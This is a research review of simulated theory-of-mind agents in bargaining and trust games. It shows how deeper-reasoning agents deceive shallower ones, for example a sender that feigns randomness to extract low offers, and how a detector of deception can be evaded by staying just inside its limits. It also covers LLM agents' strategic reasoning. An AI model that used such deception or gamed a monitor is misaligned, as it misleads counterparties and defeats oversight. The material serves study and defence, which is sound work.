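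A DoM(1) sender opens with 0.3. At a temperature of 0.01, a threshold sender would do this about once in 10 trillion games, so the receiver becomes practically certain that the sender is random. (An opening offer of 0.1 would already have made it 99.9% certain.) The sender then offers 0.1 for the remaining eleven rounds. A threshold sender would have dropped to 0 after its first offer, so each offer of 0.1 strengthens the receiver's mistaken belief. The receiver expects an average of 0.5 per round from a random sender, but it keeps getting 0.1 and accepts every time.

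A DoM(2) receiver rejects the opening offer of 0.3. The sender reasons that a receiver with a threshold of 0 would have accepted and one with a threshold of 0.35 would not, so it offers 0.4 from then on, and the receiver accepts.

| Sender | Receiver | Offers | Receiver's money | Sender's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | DoM(0) | five rejected, then 0.5 seven times | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DoM(1) | DoM(0) | 0.3 once, then 0.1 eleven times | 1.4 | 10.6 |
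| DoM(1) | DoM(2) | 0.3 rejected, then 0.4 eleven times | 4.4 | 6.6 |

A receiver that understood the DoM(1) sender would have earned 4.4 units instead of 1.4, so by the standard adopted earlier, the sender exploited the DoM(0) receiver by 3 units. Because no offer fails in this run, the two players share 12 units, compared with 7 when the receiver haggles with a threshold sender. An observer who looked only at the number of completed deals or the joint surplus would see an efficient negotiation.

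### What counts as deception, and how large it was

In *Mitigating Deception*, Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets three conditions. It must earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy. For part of the game, it must make the victim consider a false type at least as likely as the true one. The victim must also act on this belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. The definition doesn't require the deceiver to intend anything beyond maximising its reward.

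To measure the damage, they compare the victim's decision with the one an agent two levels deeper would have made in its place. Because the victim can't calculate this gap, they estimate it from the difference between the reward the victim expected and the reward it got. In their version of the ultimatum game, with a temperature of 0.1 and no receiver threshold, the DoM(1) sender kept on average 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. The receiver never changed its behaviour in response.

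The deception doesn't depend on one exact setting. Alon and colleagues report in the paranoia paper that a pilot version with 10 rounds and a temperature of 0.05 gave similar results. They also raised the temperature to 1.0, which makes all the non-random agents much more erratic. A DoM(0) receiver could then barely identify even the simple senders, and it still mistook the DoM(1) sender for a random one, though with less confidence. The sender's opening offer is convincing at low temperatures because a real threshold sender would be so predictable.

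### Why the shallower agent cannot see through it

The deception is possible because the self-reference problem from the first section prevents an agent from correctly modelling one deeper than itself. Alon and colleagues point out that even their "matched" pairs are therefore matched only from the deeper agent's side.

Self-reference prevents the shallower agent from modelling the deeper one correctly, but that alone doesn't mean it must lose money. The losses in the simulation also depend on how the researchers built the agents. Each agent assumes that the other reasons exactly one level below it, though it also allows for the random sender. A cognitive-hierarchy agent would spread its belief over all the lower levels, but it still wouldn't consider opponents at or above its own level.

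The shallow agent also relies on the best hypothesis on its list even when that hypothesis predicts badly, because it has no separate test of whether any of its hypotheses fits. A later section describes a defence based on adding such a test. The shallow agent also doesn't learn by trial and error which replies earn it more. The zero-order agents in Coloured Trails did learn this way, and could sometimes do well against a deeper partner by holding out. Alon and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which an agent learns from experience how to respond to a deeper opponent, but that agent cannot detect when it needs to.

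The deeper agent is unusually well informed, because it knows the receiver's starting beliefs, the receiver's temperature and everything the receiver has seen. If those beliefs were private, the sender would have to assign probabilities to the beliefs the receiver might have, and it couldn't be sure that a high opening offer had worked. In real negotiations, developers may therefore make an agent harder to deceive by keeping its model and settings secret.

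The sender also needs a suitable type to imitate. Dayan notes in his slides that the results depend critically on the DoM(−1) agent's strategy. If the receiver's list had contained only threshold senders, no offer could have convinced it that rejecting was useless. A deeper seller can use the same deception on a buying agent that attributes some suppliers' prices to noise and doesn't push back against them.

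### The trust game

Hula, Vilares and colleagues (2017), in *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction*, applied the interactive POMDP to a game in which the players can create far more value by cooperating. In each of 10 rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends x and the trustee returns y, the payoffs are

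investor: 20 − x + y

trustee: 3x − y

If the investor sends all 20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting 60, both end the round with 30. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor gets nothing. In equilibrium, if both players care only about money, the investor never sends any. The trustee would return nothing in the last round, so the investor would send nothing then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

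Hula and colleagues' simulated players are mostly selfish. Each player subtracts 0.4 from the value of an outcome for every unit by which its own payoff exceeds its partner's. Levels start at −1, as in DoM, and only even levels for the investor and odd levels for the trustee produce distinct behaviour. The researchers averaged the results of 200 simulated games for each pair of levels.

A level-1 trustee facing a level-0 investor returns enough in the first few rounds to win the investor's trust, and then exploits it. The investor keeps sending money until the last rounds. A level-2 investor recognises this plan and cuts its investment when the trustee begins to defect. As in the ultimatum game, whichever side is one level deeper comes out ahead. But the deeper investor gains mostly by avoiding a loss, and its defence is costly because each unit it holds back reduces the total the two players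 can share by two units.

Hula and colleagues tested reasoning levels up to 8 for the investor and 7 for the trustee. From investor level 4 onwards, they saw no qualitatively new behaviour, only small differences in how quickly investments rose or fell.

In one exception to the rule that the deeper side wins, a level-1 trustee that plans four rounds ahead deceives a level-2 investor that plans only two. A short horizon also hurts a deeper trustee. When a level-1 trustee and a level-0 investor both plan only two rounds ahead, the trustee starts exploiting the investor too early and earns much less than it would with a horizon of four. Here, unlike in Coloured Trails, the researchers varied depth and planning horizon independently, and they found that depth was not sufficient without a long enough planning horizon.

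Another variation gives the shallow player some protection. Hula and colleagues simulated level-0 investors that may become "irritated" by a disappointing return and stop cooperating for a while. A level-1 trustee that knows this returns more and waits until the late rounds to exploit the investor. A trustee that doesn't know it can cause cooperation to break down. The irritable investor gets better treatment if its partner expects it to retaliate, even though it understands the partner no better than before.

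### Hidden preferences in a shop

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the full version of the shop game in Dayan's slides. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange, loses utility equal to the distance walked, and eats the fruit. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer likes either fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second sale, and the buyer buys one fruit. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

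A naive buyer is better off choosing the apple if its value minus its distance is greater than the orange's. The two values add up to 10, and so do the two distances, so this is true exactly when the apple's value exceeds its distance. Apart from some randomness in its choices, a naive buyer who walks eight steps to the apple must value it at 8 or more. A seller one level deeper prices the next apple just below 8.

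A buyer one level deeper again can profit by taking the fruit it doesn't want. For illustration, suppose that the apple is two steps away and the orange eight, and that the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. If the buyer honestly chooses the orange, it gains 1 now. But this reveals that it values the orange at 8 or more, so the seller asks 8 for the next one and the buyer gains 1 again, for a total of 2. If the buyer takes the apple instead, it loses 1, but the seller learns only that the apple is worth at least 2 to it. A seller that maximises its expected revenue from the apple then asks 5 for it, which leaves a price of 5 for the orange. The buyer gains 4 on the orange and 3 in total. As in the ultimatum game, the deceiver accepts a small early loss to create a false belief it can exploit later.

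The sceptical seller at the next level knows that a bluffing buyer will take a nearby apple whatever its preferences, so it ignores that choice and its prices no longer depend on the distance. But if the buyer walks past a nearby orange to a distant apple, the seller treats this as stronger evidence of a preference for apples than a naive seller would, because a bluffing buyer would have taken the orange.

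Alon and colleagues use information theory to measure both effects. The mutual information between a buyer's preferences and its first choice measures how much the choice reveals about those preferences. It drops sharply when the buyer begins to bluff, especially if one fruit is close. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after the choice measures how much the choice changed them. It is smaller for the sceptical seller, and zero for some distances.

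The DoM(3) buyer, one level further up, can do little about this scepticism. It can attempt only small bluffs, mainly when the two fruits are about equally far away, and otherwise behaves much like the DoM(1) buyer. Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefit of depth levels off, at least in settings like theirs. The trust game also suggests this, but the two results are not fully independent because Dayan co-authored both studies and both use strict nesting within the same framework. The ultimatum simulations stop at DoM(2), so they can't show whether a deeper sender would recover what the DoM(2) receiver took back.

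The three games also help explain why deeper reasoning led to deception here when it often led to openness in Coloured Trails. In both cases the agent anticipates how its move will change the other player's beliefs. Alon and colleagues attribute the deception to this ability combined with conflicting interests, since the ability alone gives an agent no reason to mislead anyone.

The amount of computation grows quickly with each added level. If there are M possible models of an agent, Alon and colleagues estimate that an agent at level k must solve M^k separate decision problems. With three models, that is 9 problems at level 2 and 27 at level 3. Hula and colleagues avoided this growth by keeping the lower-level calculations in memory, so the work increased only in proportion to the level. A 10-round game between a level-4 investor and a level-3 trustee then took less than two minutes and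 0.8 gigabytes of memory. But this method was practical only if the agents planned no more than four rounds ahead. An agent with a fixed amount of computing power may therefore have to choose between reasoning more deeply and planning further ahead. Against the patient level-1 trustee, the level-2 investor needed to plan further ahead more than it needed another level of reasoning.

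## The same game with mismatched depths: when the deeper agent loses

In the repeated ultimatum game, the DoM(2) receiver did well against a DoM(1) sender, the opponent it expects. Alon and colleagues also matched it with the two simplest senders, random and threshold. It was slow to recognise the random sender, and it got worse terms from the threshold sender than a DoM(0) receiver gets.

Alon and colleagues attribute both problems to overmentalising. A DoM(k) agent models its counterparty as a DoM(k − 1) agent, so it overmentalises whenever the counterparty's real level is lower than that. They give the example of someone who waves to a friend in the street and gets no response. The friend may simply not have noticed. On a deeper reading, the friend noticed and chose to ignore the wave. On a still deeper one, the friend followed the person there to upset them by pretending not to notice.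 All three explanations fit the lack of response, so it can't rule out the more elaborate ones.

### How the deep receiver misreads simple senders

The DoM(2) receiver considers three types of sender: a random sender, a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 and a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.5. Its model of the DoM(1) sender contains a DoM(0) receiver that considers simple threshold senders, so it can represent how they behave. But it never considers that the sender it faces might be one.

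A DoM(0) receiver recognises a truly random sender after 2 rounds on average, while the DoM(2) receiver needs 5. It needs more evidence because a DoM(1) sender would also try to look random. In the meantime it may reject low offers to appear more demanding, which has no effect on a random sender. This delay probably reduces its payoff only slightly. If offers move in steps of 0.1 and a receiver with a threshold of 0 rejects every offer of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 during the three extra rounds, it loses about 0.16 units on average.

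The DoM(2) receiver makes a worse mistake with the threshold sender. This sender opens with an offer of 0, whereas a DoM(1) sender would open between 0.1 and 0.4, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. It then accepts most offers, as a DoM(0) receiver would with a random sender, and without rejections the offers stay low.

Only a rejection could disprove the receiver's false belief, and the receiver sees no point in rejecting. Rejecting can eventually become useless, as the receiver believed, because the sender never offers more than the receiver has once accepted.

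Alon and colleagues show the loss in a graph without giving figures, but an example suggests its size. Suppose the lowest possible offer is 0.1 and the receiver accepts it in all 12 rounds. The receiver earns 1.2 units and the sender keeps 10.8. If the receiver instead rejects for six rounds and then gets 0.5 in each of the remaining six, both earn 3.0. Six rejections is a cautious assumption, since the DoM(0) receiver in the earlier example needed only five and earned 3.5. Even if the receiver had to reject for nine rounds, it would earn 1.5 from the last three, which is still more than 1.2.

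In this example the threshold sender does slightly better than the DoM(1) sender, which kept 10.6 units when it deceived a DoM(0) receiver. The threshold sender has no model of the receiver and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the receiver loses money without being exploited in the sense adopted earlier.

### Suspicion and passivity

Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible explanation of paranoia, and in a separate summary they say that hyper-mentalising causes "unnecessary skepticism and loss". The DoM(2) receiver does something like rejecting good offers out of suspicion when it faces the random sender, which it can mistake for a deceiver. But its larger loss comes from accepting poor offers from the threshold sender, which it considers harmless and impossible to influence.

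The paper also describes the receiver as showing a form of helplessness and following a docile policy, words that fit this second case better. *Between prudence and paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues), the earlier workshop version, likewise separates two effects. The deep receiver takes longer to identify a random sender, and it is worse at exploiting a naive one.

The difference affects how a developer would notice the problem. An overly suspicious purchasing agent would cause failed deals and anger suppliers. A passive one would close nearly every deal, and the developer would notice a problem only by comparing its prices with those a simpler agent got from the same suppliers.

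### What happens when everyone is erratic

Alon and colleagues also ran the DoM(2) receiver at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.01. The receiver knew that this would make strategic agents much more erratic. The random sender behaved as before.

The DoM(2) receiver now attributed the random offers to erratic choices by a DoM(1) sender with a low threshold, rather than to deliberate deception. The offers were too high on average to come from a sender with a high threshold, even allowing for the noise. The receiver was still wrong, since the random sender has no strategy.

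From this comparison, Alon and colleagues conclude that a false belief in malice requires both ambiguous behaviour and the assumption that the behaviour is intentional. The runs support the part about intention fairly well, because the random sender behaves the same way at both temperatures and the suspicion disappears when the receiver has another explanation for erratic offers. The evidence that ambiguous behaviour is necessary is weaker. It comes mainly from the low-temperature runs with a threshold sender, whose offers are regular and don't make the receiver suspect a trick.

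But the abstract also says that the false belief in malice leads to a material loss, and the results don't fit this well. The severe loss occurs at low temperature, when the sender is highly predictable and the DoM(2) receiver believes that the sender has no intentions towards it. The loss therefore requires only that the receiver's list of hypotheses omits the actual sender and that a wrong hypothesis makes accepting look best, so it can occur without ambiguous behaviour or assumed intention.

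The graphs of the high-noise runs show beliefs, not earnings, so they don't show whether the benign misreading reduces earnings. Noise could help the receiver against a threshold sender. At a temperature of 0.01, a receiver that sees no benefit in rejecting will reject an offer of 0.1 by accident about once in 22,000 times. At a temperature of 1.0, it will do so nearly half the time, and these accidental rejections push the offers up. This follows from the formula for choosing actions, but Alon and colleagues don't report testing it.

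### Is depth at fault, or the list of hypotheses?

Alon and colleagues point out that the DoM(2) receiver contains the model it would need to exploit the threshold sender. It doesn't use the model because strict nesting assigns probability zero to any strategic sender below DoM(1). They suggest replacing strict nesting with a cognitive-hierarchy prior over all the lower levels, but leave testing this to future work.

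A small Bayesian calculation shows how much this could change. Offers again move in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. A threshold sender opens with 0 almost every time, a random sender does so 1 time in 11, and a DoM(1) sender practically never does. If w is the prior probability of a threshold sender and r that of a random sender, then after an opening offer of 0

P(threshold sender) = w / (w + r/11).

With strict nesting, w is 0, so the result is 0 regardless of what the sender does. If the receiver instead assigns 5% probability to threshold senders and divides the other 95% equally among its three original types, r is 31.7%, and the probability of a threshold sender rises from 5% to 63% after one offer. A receiver with no threshold loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 0. If the next offer is 0.1, as the threshold sender's rule predicts, the probability rises to 95%.

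A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, the general-purpose value for human players, gives threshold senders more weight from the start. If a DoM(−1) sender counts as a step-0 player and a DoM(1) sender as a step-2 player, the weights are 47% and 53%. Splitting the 47% equally among the random sender and the two threshold senders gives w = 31% and r = 16%.

| Receiver's prior for threshold senders | After an opening offer of 0 | After a rejection and an offer of 0.1 |
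|---|---|---|
| 0% (strict nesting) | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 63% | 95% |
| 31% (Poisson, mean 1.5) | 96% | over 99% |

The receiver keeps its protection against the DoM(1) sender. If a sender opens with 0.3, the receiver immediately gives the threshold hypothesis negligible probability and then reasons as it did before. This suggests that the problem here is the list of hypotheses, not the receiver's depth. Even with the wider list, the receiver would still be slow to recognise a random sender, because it must allow for a deceiver that imitates one.

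Alon and colleagues warn that spreading belief over several levels makes inference more complex and requires more computation. They earlier estimated the number of decision problems at M^k, so going from three models to five would raise it from 9 to 25 at level 2. The real increase should be smaller, because the receiver already works out how threshold senders behave as part of its deeper model. Choosing the weights may be the larger difficulty, since a purchasing agent that mostly meets other software has no figure comparable to the 1.5 for people.

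### One deliberate rejection

A cheaper remedy is to reject one low offer and see what happens. Suppose the sender opens with 0.1, as in the example of the passive receiver. If the sender is random, rejecting costs the receiver 0.1. If it is a threshold sender, the receiver can go on to earn 3.0 instead of 1.2, a gain of 1.8. The test pays when

1.8q > 0.1(1 − q),

where q is the probability of a threshold sender. This is true whenever q is above about 5%. The receiver should test early and on a low offer. Rejecting an offer of 0.6 from a random sender would cost six times as much, and a test after the first acceptance would come too late.

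For the strict DoM(2) receiver, however, q is zero, so it would never choose the test. Even if the developer forced it to reject once, it would misinterpret a higher second offer, because the correct explanation isn't among those it considers. The developer would have to add either a small probability for simple senders or a fixed rule, such as continuing to reject as long as each rejection brings a better offer. The fixed rule needs almost no computation, but a counterparty that knew it could improve its offers in tiny steps and waste many rounds.

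In the simulated game, a rejection loses only one round. A real supplier might sell to someone else, and an employer might withdraw a job offer. If a rejection carries a 10% risk of losing a relationship worth 3 units, the expected loss from the test rises by 0.3 units. The test also has no value in a single deal, where there is no later offer to improve. The prior over lower levels doesn't have this drawback, because it can change the receiver's beliefs before the receiver rejects anything.

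Alon and colleagues mention that an agent could also reduce its own depth after learning that its partner isn't trying to deceive it. The Groningen agents already do something similar.

### Mismatched language-model agents

*Mind Your Theory* (2024) argues that agents can often cooperate with very shallow models of each other if they share norms or goals, and that deeper reasoning is useful mainly against competitors. It also warns that deep reasoning in a cooperative task can create false beliefs about harm, but it cites the ultimatum simulations for this, so the warning isn't independent evidence.

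An experiment with language models shows that mismatched depth can cause failures even when no agent has a reason to be suspicious. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built agents that reason at order 0, 1 or 2 by making Llama 3.3 70B predict its partner's move through a fixed number of steps. All the agents use this model, so differences in general capability can't explain the results.

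In the simplest game, two agents choose between options A and B in each of 15 rounds. If they choose different options, each gets 5 points. Otherwise, they get nothing. Each agent sees only its partner's last choice, and both start with the same option, say A. An order-0 agent switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B, as the order-0 agent does.

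An order-0 agent paired with an order-2 agent scored 0 because both switched in every round. Two order-1 agents also scored 0, since each waited for the other to switch. Agents one order apart scored the maximum of 75. The order-2 agent fails with an order-0 partner because it overmentalises, as defined above, by crediting that partner with one step of reasoning too many. But it doesn't assume its partner is hostile, and it loses no more than its partner does. Mismatched pairs also did much worse in a cooking game and in two tasks where agents had to move past each other on a grid.

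Mu and colleagues then tested a remedy similar to the cognitive-hierarchy prior. Their adaptive agent considers that its partner may have order 0, 1 or 2, and gives each possibility less weight whenever it leads to a wrong prediction. In the simple game, the agent scored between 70 and 75 with partners of any fixed order. It scored 70 with order-1 partners, so it lost about one round to learning.

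How an agent uses these weights also affects the result. One version always acts on the hypothesis with the fewest errors. Two copies of it scored 0 together because they adapted in the same way at the same time. A second version picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and two copies of it scored 68. However, it scored slightly lower than the first version against order-0 and order-2 partners. A bargaining agent may well meet a copy of itself, so a developer has to test this case separately.

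The mismatch did less damage when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. An order-0 and an order-2 agent then scored 64 to 66 points, while some pairs one order apart scored lower. With an extra option, agents are more likely to choose differently by chance, and the randomness breaks up repeated collisions. The games are purely cooperative, so the results show that weighting several depths can work for language-model agents, but not how it affects the division of a surplus.

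### Do language models overestimate their opponents?

A language model that expects too much sophistication from its opponents might make the same kind of mistake as the DoM(2) receiver, even if nobody set its depth. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the beauty contest against groups of people whose descriptions came from 16 earlier experiments. They conclude that language models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* also reports that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

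The models mostly chose lower numbers than people had. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is only half or two thirds of the average. If people average 27 and the target is half the average, the best guess is about 13.5. The table compares the models' average guesses with benchmarks calculated this way for the four 18-player experiments that have human averages.

| Opponents and target | Human average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
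|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, half | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, two thirds | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, two thirds | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience, two thirds | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The average guess is below the benchmark in 11 of the 20 cases and above it in the other 9. Only Llama 4 Maverick's average is too low every time, usually by a wide margin. The two GPT models' averages are too high in three of the four experiments, so they reasoned too little against these groups. The university's claim therefore fits only some of these models.

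Alekseenko and colleagues also included two-player games, but these can't show that a model overestimates its opponent, because the lower number always wins and choosing 0 is safe whatever the opponent does. None of the models gave this reason. The researchers also told each model that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, so a guess may partly reflect how the model imagines a student would play. The prompts included no payoffs, and the models never played each other.

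The evidence of overestimation is clearer in choices that involve no opponent. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation for GPT-4o's predictions was 0.28, but they matched people's choices less well. Reasoning therefore made the predictions more accurate, even though it also made them too rational.

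Liu and colleagues note that people make a similar assumption about each other. When GPT-4o and human participants inferred somebody's preferences from a choice, their inferences correlated at 0.97. A bargaining agent that makes this assumption could mistake a careless offer for a deliberate sign of what the other side values. However, attributing too much rationality is different from attributing too many levels, because an agent can calculate expected values perfectly without modelling anyone. The models in this study date from 2024, and the gambles don't show whether the error would persist through several rounds of bargaining.

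*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found the opposite tendency in another set of beauty contests. Its agents reasoned at about level 0 to 1, below the human subjects of earlier experiments, though their choices moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds. So a developer can't assume that language models always err in the same direction.

People may also overestimate language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025; abstract quoted in Schneier, *Human Trust of AI Agents*) describes a laboratory experiment in which the same people played a beauty contest for real money against other people and against language models. They chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose 0. In a game with many players, 0 would be too low against opponents that guess around 20, as GPT-4o did in several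 of the experiments above.

Experience with a particular opponent can correct such expectations if the agent can learn from it. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model poker agents with a memory of earlier hands abandoned theoretically optimal play when an opponent showed a weakness. One agent noted that an opponent, Doyle, tended to fold to aggressive bets late in a hand. It then bluffed over three rounds of betting, and Doyle folded. The strict DoM(2) receiver also remembers every offer, but it can't infer that a sender is simply reacting to rejections, because that isn't among the types of sender it considers.

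## A shallow agent that detects deception it cannot model

Adding simpler senders to the DoM(2) receiver's list helps it with opponents that reason less deeply than it expects, but not with deeper ones, which it can't model accurately. Alon and colleagues designed the ℵ-IPOMDP, first posted in 2024 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2026, to deal with these deeper opponents. The agent keeps its limited model but checks whether the opponent's actions and its own earnings fit what the model predicts. If they fit none of the types on its list, it switches to an out-of-belief policy, a fallback that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the opponent.

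Alon and colleagues compare this to an ant colony with a parasite that looks like an ant. The guards can notice that the intruder eats instead of working, even if they don't know what it is. The ℵ (aleph) marks opponents the agent has no model of.

A deceiver that imitated a random sender perfectly would make high offers as often as low ones, and the receiver would lose nothing. To profit from the disguise, the deceiver has to depart from it at some point. The receiver then earns less than it expected, so it can check its earnings as well as the offers.

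### Two tests

After every round, the agent runs two tests for each type of opponent on its list. The first looks at the opponent's actions. If a type's actions don't depend on what happened before, the agent can compare frequencies. The opponent passes if, for every action a,

|F̂(a) − F_θ(a)| ≤ δ · F_θ(a),

where F̂(a) is the share of rounds in which the opponent has taken action a, F_θ(a) is the share expected from type θ, and δ is the tolerance. A random sender with 11 possible offers should make each of them in about 9% of rounds. A sender that offers 0.1 in 11 of 12 rounds makes that offer 92% of the time, so it fails by a wide margin. But after one round, a single offer has a frequency of 100%, and even a truly random sender fails unless δ is at least 10. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ change from round to round.

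This comparison doesn't suit a threshold sender, whose next offer depends on the last reply. For the ultimatum game, they use the file-compression program gzip instead. The agent simulates 200 sequences of offers for each type, compresses each one, and records the compression ratios. It then compresses the real sequence, which passes if

q_δ ≤ c ≤ q_(1−δ),

where c is the real sequence's ratio and q_δ is the value below which a fraction δ of the simulated ratios fall. A long run of identical offers compresses much better than random offers do, so it falls outside the range. This makes repetition count as evidence, which it didn't in the DoM(0) receiver's Bayesian update.

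A larger δ makes the agent stricter in the gzip test. The middle 80% of simulated sequences pass when δ is 0.1, but only the middle 40% pass when it is 0.3. In the frequency test, a larger δ makes the agent more tolerant.

The second test applies the same idea to the agent's total earnings:

q_ω ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≤ q_(1−ω).

Here r₁ to r_t are the rewards so far, and the limits come from simulated games against the type in question. The deceptive sender in the earlier worked example offered 0.3 in the first round and 0.1 in every round after that. After three rounds, the receiver has a total of 0.5. A truly random sender would have given it at least 0.8 in about nine games out of ten, so with an ω of 0.1 the random type fails in round 3.

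A type stays on the list only if it has passed both tests in every round so far. The agent can't bring back a type it has ruled out, because Alon and colleagues assume that an opponent's type doesn't change during the game. As they wrote the algorithm, the agent turns to its fallback only when no type is left, so one surviving type is enough to keep it on its normal policy, even if the agent's beliefs favour a type that has failed.

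### Why the threat must be credible

In a zero-sum game, the agent falls back on minimax, choosing the action whose worst possible result is best. This guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent. In the ultimatum game, a receiver can guarantee itself only 0, so minimax gives it no protection. Alon and colleagues instead use a grim trigger, in which the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game.

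This punishment also hurts the receiver. If it detects the deception after round 3, it could still earn 0.9 units by accepting 0.1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. Rejecting every offer deprives the sender of 8.1 units but leaves the receiver with nothing from those rounds. A receiver that reconsidered at this point would accept, and a sender that reasoned more deeply would predict that and ignore the threat.

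The threat works only if the receiver can't reconsider and the sender knows this. Both are true in the simulation, because the fallback is part of the receiver's program and the DoM(1) sender simulates that program in full. The irritable investors in the trust game relied on the same kind of threat.

Keeping an agent's model and settings secret could therefore weaken deterrence, even though it would make the agent harder to deceive. A developer might announce that its agent stops trading after suspicious behaviour, without revealing the exact limits. The counterparty would then have to leave a safety margin, although it might doubt that the rule exists.

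### Results in the ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues gave the detector to a DoM(0) receiver and simulated at least 20 games for each combination of five δ values and five ω values. The DoM(1) sender still pretended to be random, but it could no longer repeat one low offer. It varied its offers to pass the gzip test and made some higher ones to pass the earnings test. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

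The ratio can fall even when the receiver earns less. Suppose the sender's total falls from 10.8 to 4 and the receiver's from 1.2 to 0.8. The ratio drops by 44%, from 9 to 5, but both agents earn less. In an earlier version of the paper, Alon and colleagues called the outcome "more equitable (if potentially less lucrative)".

The receiver's earnings depended on which sender it met. For comparison, a deceived receiver earns 0.1 per round without the detector.

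| Sender | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| DoM(1), threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | better for most settings, about 0.2 at best |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | below 0.1, except with δ and ω both at 0.1 |
| Truly random | 0.5 | about 0.4 even with tolerant settings, and far less with strict ones |

The sender with a threshold of 0.1 stays within the limits as long as it still profits. When the required offers become too expensive, it makes a low offer, which triggers the punishment. With δ and ω both at 0.3, this happened after six rounds. The sender with a threshold of 0.5 has less room to raise its offers, so it usually triggers the punishment early. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence because the sender also loses much of its income. It is a success for the receiver only if the receiver can find another partner or the sender behaves better next time,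 and the simulation includes neither possibility.

Overall, the earnings test was more likely than the gzip test to trigger first. The gzip test mattered more in early rounds and when the limits on earnings were wide. A developer who could use only one test would probably do better with the earnings test, at least in games where the agent sees its rewards during play.

### A game with a hidden payoff table

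In the zero-sum game from the first section, only the row player can know which of two payoff tables, G1 or G2, applies. The table stays the same for all 12 rounds. In each round, the row player chooses T or B while the column player chooses L, M or R. The numbers below are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| Row player's choice | G1: L | G1: M | G1: R | G2: L | G2: M | G2: R |
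|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Both players see each other's choices after every round and learn their payoffs only at the end.

Suppose the table is G1. A naive row player that knows this and expects the column player to choose at random plays T, which yields 2 on average, compared with two thirds for B. A DoM(0) column player infers from T that the table is G1 and chooses M, so both players get 0.

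A DoM(1) row player plays B instead, as a naive player would in G2. The column player concludes that the table is G2 and chooses L to get 0, but loses 4 points because the table is G1. The row player is ahead by an average of 7 points per round, close to the maximum of 8.

A DoM(2) column player recognises the bluff and chooses R, which wins 2 points from a row player that is playing B. The DoM(1) row player can't explain this choice by any strategy it knows, so it attributes it to randomness and keeps losing 2 points per round.

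Alon and colleagues then gave the detector to the DoM(1) row player. Because the payoffs are hidden, the row player can use only the test of actions. The frequency version of that test is enough, since the row player expects the column player to choose the same column almost every time. The repeated choice of R triggers the detector. The row player then follows minimax and switches to T, whose worst result in G1 is 0, while B's worst is −2. The column player's best reply is M, and both players get 0.

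The deeper player's lead thus falls from 4 points per round to none. The defence works better here than in the ultimatum game because the fallback protects the row player directly, without requiring it to harm itself or make a threat the opponent believes. But the row player has this safe option only because it knows the payoff table. An uninformed column player following the same rule would choose R, where it could still lose 2 points per round.

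### Staying just within the limits

Alon and colleagues accept that a deeper agent can simulate the detector and take as much as possible without setting it off. They assume from the start that this agent knows exactly how the detector works. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. The detector doesn't make the deeper agent honest, and it encourages new forms of deception. But avoiding detection costs that agent money, they argue, so it gains less from deceiving.

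How much less depends on how strict the detector is, and a stricter detector also punishes honest partners more often. In a simplified version of the ultimatum game, for example, the receiver checks its earnings once, after four rounds. If the total is at or below a cut-off, it rejects the remaining eight offers. Otherwise it accepts them all. An honest random sender offers 0.5 on average, so the receiver loses an average of 4 units with each false alarm. The deceiver normally offers 0.3 once and then 0.1, but if it knows the cut-off, it offers just enough in the first four rounds to pass.

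| Cut-off | False alarms with a random sender | Earned from a random sender | Earned from a deceiver that doesn't know the cut-off | Earned from a deceiver that knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | 6.00 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 5.97 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 6.8% | 5.73 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 1.6 | 30% | 4.81 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

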